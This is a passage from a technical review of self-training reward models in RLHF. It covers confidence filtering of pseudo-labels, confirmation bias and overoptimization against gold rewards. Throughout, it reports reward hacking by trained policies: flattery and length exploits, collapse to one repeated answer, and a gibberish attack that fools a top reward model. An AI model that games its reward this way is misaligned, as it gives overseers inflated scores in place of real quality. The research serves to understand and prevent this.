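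Models can also disagree because people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained ensembles of eight reward models to match the share of people who preferred each response, and they matched it better than any single model that always picks one winner could. If people split 60 to 40, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16, whereas an ensemble that splits five to three has an error of less than 0.001. A single Bradley-Terry model doesn't have this limitation, since it can predict 0.6. When people are split on a pair, the ensemble should be split too, and a filter that removes such pairs leaves the student with too few examples of responses that deserve similar scores.

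## Why can exploits receive the most confident labels?

Filtering by confidence relies on a reward model's confident labels being usually correct, which they are on ordinary pairs. *CAMEL* (2026), which trains a language model to judge pairs of responses, found that accuracy rose sharply with the judge's margin and that most errors occurred at low confidence. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern with their reward models. Exploits can reverse this pattern because a policy finds them by searching for high scores.

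### True reward plus error

Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error:

$$r = r^* + \epsilon$$

Suppose that, for a given prompt, both terms are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, with standard deviations $s$ for the true reward and $u$ for the error. A proxy score of $x$ can come from any error $\epsilon$ combined with a true reward of $x - \epsilon$. The likelihood of each combination is proportional to

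$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\epsilon)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2u^2}\right)$$

Completing the square in $\epsilon$ gives a normal distribution whose mean is the expected error. The rest of the score is the expected true reward:

$$E[\epsilon \mid r = x] = \frac{u^2}{s^2+u^2}\,x \qquad\qquad E[r^* \mid r = x] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+u^2}\,x$$

With $s = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, error makes up a fifth of the score on average. An output that scores 2.5 has an expected true reward of 2.0, and one that scores 5 has an expected true reward of 4.0, so a higher score still means a better output on average.

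The same holds for pairs. If the margin is $m$, the true difference averages $0.8m$, so picking the best and worst samples inflates the margin by a quarter but doesn't reverse the label. A label with a margin of 1 is correct 90% of the time, and one with a margin of 2 is correct 99% of the time. Even if the error varied three times as much as the true reward, a label with a margin of 2 would be correct 56% of the time, which is better than chance but far below the model's confidence of 0.88.

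Gao and colleagues derived the same formula and pointed out that, if no other effect were involved, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments, gold reward eventually fell, which they attribute mainly to the policy drifting away from the reward model's training data.

### Adding rare exploits

A small share of exploits can break the pattern. In an invented example, 99% of a policy's outputs are ordinary, with the standard deviations above (1 for true reward and 0.5 for error). The other 1% are exploits with a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of −3. Their error of 7 is 14 times the standard deviation of the ordinary error, so the normal model would almost never produce an error that large.

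Suppose each training pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of N samples, as in West-of-N. The confidences below are calculated from the average highest score and the average lowest score.

| | N = 4 | N = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the samples include an exploit | 4% | 47% |
| Confidence, ordinary pair | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| Confidence, pair with an exploit | 0.993 | 0.999 |

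An exploit pair gets the higher confidence in both cases. A larger N makes the two confidences more alike but also makes exploits much more common in the training pairs.

At N = 64, the exploit's label is wrong about 93% of the time. (In the remaining cases, the lowest-scored ordinary output is even worse than the exploit.) Raising the confidence threshold makes the accepted labels less accurate:

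| Confidence threshold | Pairs accepted | Accepted pairs with an exploit | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 47% | 56% |
| 0.995 | 71% | 66% | 38% |
| 0.998 | 42% | 87% | 20% |

A threshold of 0.998 requires a margin of 6.2. Only about 9% of sets without an exploit contain two outputs that far apart, compared with 78% of sets with an exploit. The filter therefore discards most of the correct labels and keeps most of the wrong ones. The theorem behind West-of-N doesn't rule this out, because its error limit has to cover the worst output.

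Discarding the *most* confident pairs would work very well in this example, but only because every exploit has the same high score. Nearly all the pairs with a confidence below 0.995 are therefore ordinary ones with correct labels. The scores of real exploits vary, and a cap on confidence would also remove many of the clearest ordinary comparisons.

The result depends on the exploit scoring higher than nearly all ordinary outputs. If its proxy reward were 2 instead of 4, it would be the highest-scored output in only about 10% of the sets of 64 outputs that contained an exploit. Taking more samples can therefore protect the labels from weak exploits but make them more vulnerable to strong ones.

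### Where the large errors come from

#### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network becomes more confident on inputs far from its training data. ReLU networks are built from units that pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each.

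As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the score for each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The classifier's confidence therefore approaches 1 for almost any starting input. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard way to reduce overconfidence, only delays this.

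The same argument applies to a reward model of this type. When $\alpha$ is large enough, the score of an output scaled by $\alpha$ is $g\alpha + c$ for some constants $g$ and $c$. As $\alpha$ grows, the model becomes almost certain that the output is better than any fixed alternative if $g$ is positive, or worse if $g$ is negative. For an arbitrary unfamiliar output, $g$ could have either sign, but a policy trained to raise its score will favor directions in which $g$ is positive.

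The theorem doesn't apply directly to language reward models, because nobody can multiply a piece of text by 1,000 and language models usually normalize their internal values before the final score. Hein and colleagues note a similar limit for images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Their measurements are still useful because they kept pixel values within the allowed range. The table shows the average confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column is for a classifier that was also trained to be unsure about noise.

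| Images | Ordinary training | Trained to be unsure about noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs of other classes | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, the classifier was less confident on random noise than on its test photographs, but a search near the noise found images on which it was completely confident. Unfamiliarity and optimization together therefore caused more overconfidence than unfamiliarity alone.

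The special training nearly eliminated confidence in noise but didn't reduce it for realistic photographs of unfamiliar classes. A padded or flattering answer is probably more like those photographs than like noise, since it's fluent text that differs from the human-labeled data in only a few respects. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to a classifier can prevent arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. This guarantee, too, applies to distant inputs, and many exploits may be too close to the data for it to help.

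#### Features that stop indicating quality

A reward model can also make large errors by extrapolating a pattern that held in its training data. For example, Gao and colleagues write that if longer answers were always better in the data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit.

A pattern that is weak in the human data can still produce confident mistakes later. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words. If two answers in the human data differ by 50 words, length contributes a margin of 0.1, which gives a confidence of 0.52. If the policy learns to add 1,500 words, length alone contributes a margin of 3.0, which gives a confidence of 0.95. The weight on length hasn't changed, but the policy's answers are now far outside the range where people's choices supported that weight.

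*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced several of these patterns to a widely used preference dataset. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward margin of 0.18 is enough to produce a 54.4% preference. A preference this weak wouldn't push a pair over a threshold of 0.8 by itself, so confident errors would require the reward model to exaggerate the preference or the policy to combine several such features.

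#### Training moves the policy toward positive errors

Best-of-N selection searches among outputs that the policy already produces. Reinforcement learning also changes how often it produces them. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the training objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting policy's probability of output $y$. This multiplies the odds of an output by a factor that depends on its whole proxy reward, including the error. Two outputs of equal quality don't stay equally likely if the reward model overrates one of them.

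In the example with 1% exploits, exploits would make up 6% of outputs at $\beta = 2$ and 23% at $\beta = 1$. The average proxy reward would rise from 0.04 at the start to 0.83 at $\beta = 2$ and 1.88 at $\beta = 1$. The average true reward would rise from −0.03 to 0.29 and then fall to 0.09, because the larger share of exploits would cancel most of the improvement in ordinary outputs.

Once exploits are this common, many random pairs include one, even without selecting for extreme samples. The share of random pairs with exactly one exploit rises from 2% at the start to 35% at $\beta = 1$. By then, the average proxy reward of ordinary outputs has risen to 1.25, but an exploit still scores 2.75 points higher than that average. This gap gives the wrong label a confidence of 0.94, above SSRM's threshold of 0.8.

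### Measured cases

The clearest demonstration of extreme confidence is in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026). Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained a language model to get higher scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Before scoring each response, they reinterpreted its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) under a different vocabulary, turning it into gibberish. They did this in two ways and compared the results with answers from GPT-5 and with random tokens.

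| Text | Average score | Scored above the GPT-5 answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – |
| Gibberish, another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

Even the smaller average margin over GPT-5, about 16 points, gives a confidence above 0.9999999 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The gibberish would pass any practical confidence threshold as the better response. The random tokens scored about 21 points below the GPT-5 answers, so the model would label those pairs correctly, also with near certainty. The confident errors came from the search for high scores, as they did with Hein and colleagues' noise images.

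This was a deliberate attack, with no KL penalty and a scrambled vocabulary that ordinary RLHF doesn't use. It proves that a highly ranked reward model can make enormous errors, but a normal policy would be much less likely to reach these particular errors.

More plausible mistakes are also common. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one with a targeted flaw. Most of the pairs cover law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model then added the flaw while keeping the length and structure nearly the same, so length can't explain the errors on those pairs.

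Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but these averages include much worse results on particular flaws. One model averaged 74.2% but chose the good answer only 21.4% of the time when the hacked answer had dropped appropriate caveats. If a policy learned to drop such caveats, that model would get most of the resulting labels wrong.

*HARVE* also provides evidence that these errors are systematic. It takes pairs that fooled a reward model and finds the average difference between the model's internal representations of the hacked and good answers. It then makes the final score less sensitive to differences in that direction. This raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 points on pairs the method hadn't used, which would not be expected if the errors were random and had no common direction to remove.

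Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs in which one answer had been rewritten to be longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or with more jargon. The models disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 39.4% of the pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs, so their pseudo-labels there would be wrong more often than right. On average, the added features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

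Neither study reports how large the margins were on the wrong pairs, so they show that reward models often prefer bad answers, but not that the models do so with high confidence. The flawed answers came from language models asked to add a specific problem, and a policy trained against the scores might find stronger exploits.

Optimization doesn't always uncover such errors. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of reward hacking in their math training, even though their judge never saw the correct answers. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached by training with the answer key. But math answers are either right or wrong, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. Longer training, a stronger policy or a less clear-cut task could give a different result.

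### When exploits don't get confident labels

Some exploits raise the score only slightly. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* compares two policies. One trained on a reward model alone. The other also received penalties whenever it showed a behavior that a separate language model had identified as a likely exploit. The table shows averages from late in training.

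| Task and policy | Reward model score | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counseling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 12.19 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 10.93 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the reward model gave higher scores to the policy that did worse on the benchmark. The average margin was 0.08 for counseling and 1.26 for creative writing. If these are ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, those margins correspond to confidences of 0.52 and 0.78, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject a pair with either margin. But individual pairs vary around these averages, so some wrong labels would still pass, especially in creative writing.

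Other bad outputs may tie with good ones. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe how a flawed reward model can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The margin between them is then zero, so a filter drops the pair. This prevents a wrong label but doesn't correct the reward model.

Margins can also shrink during training. Huang and colleagues, who developed R2M, found that responses to the same prompt became more alike late in reinforcement learning and often received nearly identical scores. They added a training term to spread the scores apart. This should help when small differences in score reflect quality, but it could also turn a slight preference for an exploit into a confident one.

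A pair also provides no information about an exploit that both outputs share. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so the bonus for a shared exploit cancels out, however large it is.

Pairs reinforce an exploit when only one of the two outputs has it. If 60% of a policy's outputs open with "Okay", as in the counseling experiment, 48% of random pairs contain exactly one such output. If the share reaches 95%, only about 10% of pairs do. The exploit then gets less reinforcement from random pairs, even though it appears in almost every output.

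Choosing the best and worst samples weakens this protection. If each of 64 independent samples has a 95% chance of containing an exploit, there is still a 96% chance that at least one lacks it. If the exploit adds enough to the score, a sample without it will score lowest, and the reward model will confidently label that sample as worse than one with the exploit.

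## When do the reward model's errors grow from round to round?

A wrong pseudo-label does most of its harm in the next round, when a student trained on it labels new pairs. Whether the error then grows or fades depends mainly on whether the other labels in the training set reinforce or contradict it.

### Confirmation bias in image classification

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied how confirmation bias develops in an image classifier. They trained it on a few labeled CIFAR-10 images, then on the whole set, replacing the pseudo-labels with the network's latest predictions after every pass through the data. Training on these soft labels alone would change the network little, but the loss also included an entropy term that pushed each prediction toward a single class, so the network could still grow more certain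 of its own guesses.

The table shows the error rates for two numbers of labeled photographs.

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudo-labels, no remedy | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both remedies | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Training on the labeled photographs alone gave an error of about 19% with 4,000 labels and 44% with 500. Those runs used somewhat different settings and test images, so the comparison is rough. Pseudo-labels therefore helped a good starting model a lot and seem to have made a poor one worse. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty about the images it got wrong rose dramatically during training.

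The first remedy is to put more labeled images in each batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, an average batch contains about one labeled image, so the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. Requiring 16 labeled images per batch gives the correct labels more influence. Requiring 64 worked less well, with an error of 19.4%, perhaps because the network then overfits the 500 labeled images.

Mixup, the second remedy, trains the network on weighted blends of two images and their labels, which makes its predictions less extreme. It would be harder to apply to a reward model, because blending two responses doesn't produce a usable response. Blending the model's internal representations of the two responses might work instead.

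How well the remedies worked depended on the network's architecture. A different architecture still had an error of 29.5% with both remedies and 500 labels, and needed two more kinds of regularization to reach 10.9%.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that, on images, confirmation bias is worse with fewer labels and more accurate early pseudo-labels improve the final result. It suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong labels may happen early in training.

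### One feature over several rounds

A reward model with a single feature shows how the loop works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response scores $w$ if it opens with a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. Only pairs in which exactly one response has the compliment can affect $w$. If that response wins $n_w$ of these pairs and loses $n_l$, the loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share of wins:

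$$\sigma(w) = \frac{n_w}{n_w+n_l} \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \log\frac{n_w}{n_l}$$

People in this example don't care about compliments, but the response with the compliment happened to win 15 of the 20 human-labeled pairs. The fitted weight is $\log(15/5) = 1.10$, and the confidence is 0.75. An irrelevant feature does this well by luck about 2% of the time, so a reward model with 100 irrelevant features would probably pick up one or two of these biases from 20 pairs.

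Now the reward model labels 200 new pairs in which only one response has a compliment, and it prefers that response every time. With hard labels, the record becomes 215 wins and 5 losses, so the weight rises to 3.76 and the confidence to 0.98. With soft labels, each new pair counts as 0.75 of a win and 0.25 of a loss. The record becomes 165 to 55, and the weight stays at 1.10.

Training the policy makes the hard-label case worse. Suppose 5% of the original policy's outputs open with a compliment, and each round restarts from this original policy and trains it against the latest reward model, with a KL penalty of weight 1. The best policy multiplies the original odds of a compliment by $e^w$, which here is the ratio of wins to losses. The reward model then labels 850 random pairs of the new policy's outputs, and all earlier pseudo-labels stay in the training set.

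| Round | Outputs with a compliment | New pseudo-labels | Wins to losses | Weight | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | 5% | – | 15 to 5 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 14% | 200 | 215 to 5 | 3.76 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 69% | 361 | 576 to 5 | 4.75 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 86% | 207 | 783 to 5 | 5.05 | 0.994 |

Without self-training, the share of outputs with a compliment would have stopped at 14%. The first round of pseudo-labels adds most of the reward model's error, and the effect on the policy appears one round later. By the third round, compliments are so common that fewer pairs differ in whether they contain one, so the reward model's weight on compliments grows more slowly. If each round replaced the old pseudo-labels instead of keeping them, that weight would settle at about 4.1.

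A confidence threshold can stop a weak bias from growing but let a slightly stronger one through. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 would have prevented the growth by excluding all 200 first-round pairs, which had a confidence of 0.75. If the compliment had won 17 of the 20 human pairs, the confidence would have been 0.85, and the threshold would have excluded none of the 200 pairs.

A weak bias can also pass the threshold when other features favor the same response, as in the earlier example, where the filter kept only the pairs whose more accurate response was also longer.

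### What makes an error grow or fade

The example gives a simple condition. Let $c$ be the reward model's confidence in the feature after fitting $n$ pairs, and suppose the next round adds $M$ labels, of which a share $s$ favor the feature. The new confidence is

$$c' = \frac{n\,c + M\,s}{n + M}$$

This is a weighted average, so the confidence moves toward $s$. The bias grows if the new labels favor the feature more often than the model already predicts, and shrinks if they favor it less often.

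The reward model's own hard labels have $s = 1$ whenever $c$ is above one half, so any bias grows. Soft labels have $s = c$, which leaves the bias unchanged. If the labels came from a source whose mistakes were unrelated to compliments, about half of them would favor the compliment. Adding 200 of those labels to the original 20 pairs would give 115 wins and 105 losses, and the confidence would fall to 0.52. Such a source could make many mistakes and still remove the bias, because reversing a random 30% of its labels would move $s$ closer to one half but never past it.

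Human labels help correct an error only if the compared responses differ in the feature the reward model misjudges. New comparisons in which both responses have a compliment, or neither does, change neither count. After the first round above, it would take 200 human comparisons in which only one response has a compliment, with people choosing that response half the time, just to bring the confidence back down to 0.75.

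Giving the old human labels more weight, as Arazo and colleagues did, has a limited effect. Counting each of the 20 human pairs ten times changes the record after the first round to 350 wins and 50 losses, which lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. Extra weight can't bring the confidence below 0.75, because the original bias came from the human pairs.

Restarting the student from scratch doesn't help here either, because the fitted weight depends only on the labels. Restarting is more useful when a model keeps training on its own labels without human ones. The response with the compliment then never loses, so $\log(n_w/n_l)$ is infinite and the weight slowly rises for as long as training continues. Restarting resets the weight but leaves the wrong labels, which will make it rise again. SSRM restarted its reward models every round, yet PairRM, which received no new human labels, still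 got worse on Chat Hard.

### When agreement is the reward

The most extensive evidence on closed loops comes from language models that reward themselves on problems with a single correct answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each math problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. They rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer, updated the model and repeated the process.

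On two sets of problems, this worked about as well as training with the true answers. On the harder DAPO set, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the accuracy that training with the true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence jumped. The model had started writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward because giving the same answer every time guarantees unanimous agreement.

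Other groups have seen the same failure. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the model came to answer "1" to almost every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

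In that case, the model could still do the calculation. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly found that models trained by majority vote scored about the same on coding and general knowledge tests before and after their math training collapsed. The damage can therefore be narrow, much as a policy can learn one exploit without losing its other abilities.

#### Why a wrong majority wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that the loop makes whichever answer starts out most common more probable. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, each full round of optimization multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the correct one has 35%, and $\beta = 1$. Over three rounds, the wrong answer rises to 64%, 83% and then 93%, while the correct one falls to 4%. In practice, a single training step makes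 only part of the change of a full round. The proof also assumes that the same answer remains the most common, but the result holds whether or not that answer is correct.

In experiments on 25 separate problems, using a related reward based on the model's certainty, training changed whether the model's top answer was correct on only three. On the other 22, it strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process under majority voting as a race between the leading answers that is decided early in training.

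Taking more samples makes the vote steadier but cannot correct a majority that is wrong to begin with. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a small model on competition problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among its samples rose almost to 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

Part of the error is also random, and averaging can reduce it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, took one fixed response and drew 100 different sets of 15 other responses to vote alongside it. The same response earned a reward in some sets and a penalty in others. Averaging over many sets removes this randomness, but if most of the policy's answers share a mistake, the averaged reward will still reflect it.

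#### Noise and self-feedback

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separate how wrong the rewards are from how closely they follow the policy's own opinion. For $G$ responses to one problem, their two main measures are

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*| \qquad\qquad \text{self-feedback} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ is the correct reward, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reward the policy's own samples would produce. Ordinary majority voting always has a self-feedback of 1, because $r_i$ and $\tilde r_i$ are identical.

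When the majority answer is wrong, higher confidence in it increases the noise. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. If 6 responses share the winning wrong answer, those 6 and the 4 correct ones get the wrong reward, so the noise is 10/16, or 0.63. If 10 share it, the noise rises to 0.88. When the majority answer is right, the noise is zero whatever the size of the majority.

To study these effects separately, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately corrupted the rewards. More noise in the rewards slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Stronger self-feedback improved the result when the majority answer was right and reinforced the mistake when it was wrong.

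A reward model that underrates some good responses wastes part of the training signal, whereas overrating bad responses rewards the policy for producing them, so it can learn to exploit the error.

### Wrong labels that cancel out

Some results seem to contradict the idea that wrong labels build on each other. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on just 32 problems, almost all of which had a wrong majority answer, and it still improved on two separate math tests. Training sets of up to 128 problems didn't cause collapse within 600 steps, but sets of 512 or more did. The model stayed closer to its starting point on the small sets, which suggests that it memorized a few answers instead of learning errors that carry over to other problems.

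Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a more general explanation. All prompts share one set of parameters, so what matters is whether the errors on different prompts push those parameters in the same direction. If $B$ errors each push with strength $e$, and $\rho$ measures their average alignment, the squared length of the combined push is

$$B\,e^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

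The combined push from 200 errors of strength 1 has a length of about 14 if the errors are unrelated, but 47 if they have an alignment of only 0.05. The gap widens as errors accumulate. The correct part of the training signal is also aligned across prompts, so in a large batch it overwhelms unrelated errors but not aligned ones.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the update from various rewards with the update from true answers, on the same responses. In the table, 1 means that the two expected updates point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. (An estimate can slightly exceed 1 by chance.)

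| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with true answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True answers, some reversed according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True answers, more reversed according to length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Existing reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

The same error rate was harmless in one case but nearly ruined the update in another. This is strong evidence that how errors are related matters more than how many there are, at least for a single update.

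Wilson and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about long training, because their runs lasted 26 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after hundreds. Over nine steps, the errors from majority voting already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The two groups' findings are consistent if a model's mistakes are mostly specific to each problem at first, and the model later learns one that is rewarded on every problem, such as always answering "1".

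### Loosening the loop

One way to weaken the loop is to keep the labels fixed while the policy changes. Shafayat and colleagues computed majority answers once, from the original model, and trained on those. This made training much more stable, with about the same performance. But Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh labels, although the two sets were nearly equally accurate. Old labels seem safer but less informative, and deciding how often to retrain a reward model involves the same trade-off.

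Training on easier problems helped too. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the problems with the strongest majorities, a selection that requires no true answers, and avoided collapse over three passes through the data. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities are much more common on hard problems. A collapsed model also produces strong majorities, so it is safer to select problems using the original model. A small set of problems with true answers gives a more direct check, and setting aside 1% of the data was enough to show when to stop training.

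Tan and colleagues instead combined the votes of two policies trained on different problems. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 33.0% for ordinary majority voting and 38.9% for training with true answers. Removing the second policy hurt performance more than removing any other part. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

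### What changes with a separate reward model

A separate reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy cannot raise its scores just by agreeing with itself. It has to find outputs that the reward model already overrates, and it influences the labels only once the reward model is retrained on those outputs. In most of the methods above, human comparisons also stay in the training set. If all of the policy's outputs become the same, the margins fall to zero and a confidence filter accepts nothing, whereas a majority vote gives identical answers full reward.

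These differences should make a sudden collapse less likely. Using the policy as its own judge can give worse results than voting. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, a model that graded its own solutions fell from 25.7% to 13.4% accuracy after training. SAVE's reward model also deteriorated when it labeled responses by the group average.

A reward model is more vulnerable than majority voting in one respect, because its errors are more often shared across prompts. A wrong majority answer to one math problem usually has little bearing on the next problem, but a preference for compliments or length affects almost every prompt. Wilson and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.054 between the existing reward model's errors on different prompts, compared with 0.0003 for majority voting, which was no higher than for random rewards. The reward model's update still pointed in almost the right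 direction, but no policy had yet been trained against that model. Optimizing a policy against it would make outputs that trigger the shared errors more common, and training the reward model on hard pseudo-labels for those outputs would then reinforce the errors.

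## Does self-training delay overoptimization when measured against gold reward?

A standard test for overoptimization has existed since 2022, but no published study appears to have used it to compare a frozen reward model with one retrained on its own confident labels for policy samples. In the closest experiment, which took its labels from agreement between samples, the retrained reward model did worse than the frozen one in three of four settings.

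### The gold-reward test

Gao and colleagues designed a test in which a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of policy samples, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues, who used a similar setup, explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

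A policy then optimized a proxy, through either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and Gao and colleagues plotted both rewards against KL divergence. Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

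Both curves start at zero. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly overoptimization bends the curve down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

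Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The table applies the reinforcement learning formula to three reward models with invented coefficients.

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Peak gold reward | At KL 20 | At KL 55 | At KL 100 |
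| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.79 at KL 20 | 1.79 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Retrained, later and higher peak | 1.0 | 0.36 | 2.13 at KL 35 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 1.71 |
| Retrained, later but lower peak | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.48 at KL 55 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.39 |

Lowering $\beta$ by 10% raises the peak gold reward by 19% and moves the peak from KL 20 to KL 35. The retrained reward model in the last row also delays the peak. It is worse than the frozen one for a developer who can stop when gold reward peaks, but better for one who can't tell when that happens and trains too long. Comparing the two models only at KL 20 would favor the frozen one, while comparing them only at KL 100 would favor the retrained one.

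A delay measured in training steps can be misleading. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not measurably improve gold reward at a given KL divergence. Self-training could have a similar effect if it slowed the policy's learning by reducing the reward model's margins. A convincing delay would therefore have to appear when gold reward is plotted against KL divergence, with equal compute for the policies trained with the original and self-trained reward models. Peak gold reward would also have to be no lower with self-training.

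Larger proxies and more labeled data both reduced overoptimization, but repeated training on the same data did not. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially higher gold reward. So for self-training to delay overoptimization, pseudo-labels must provide something that more passes over the human labels would not.

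### The closest experiments

Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to compare their reweighting method with RLP, a baseline that labels policy samples by agreement. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | RLP | Reweighted original labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
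| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 57.1 | 71.4 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 72.8 | 87.7 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 60.8 | 68.5 |

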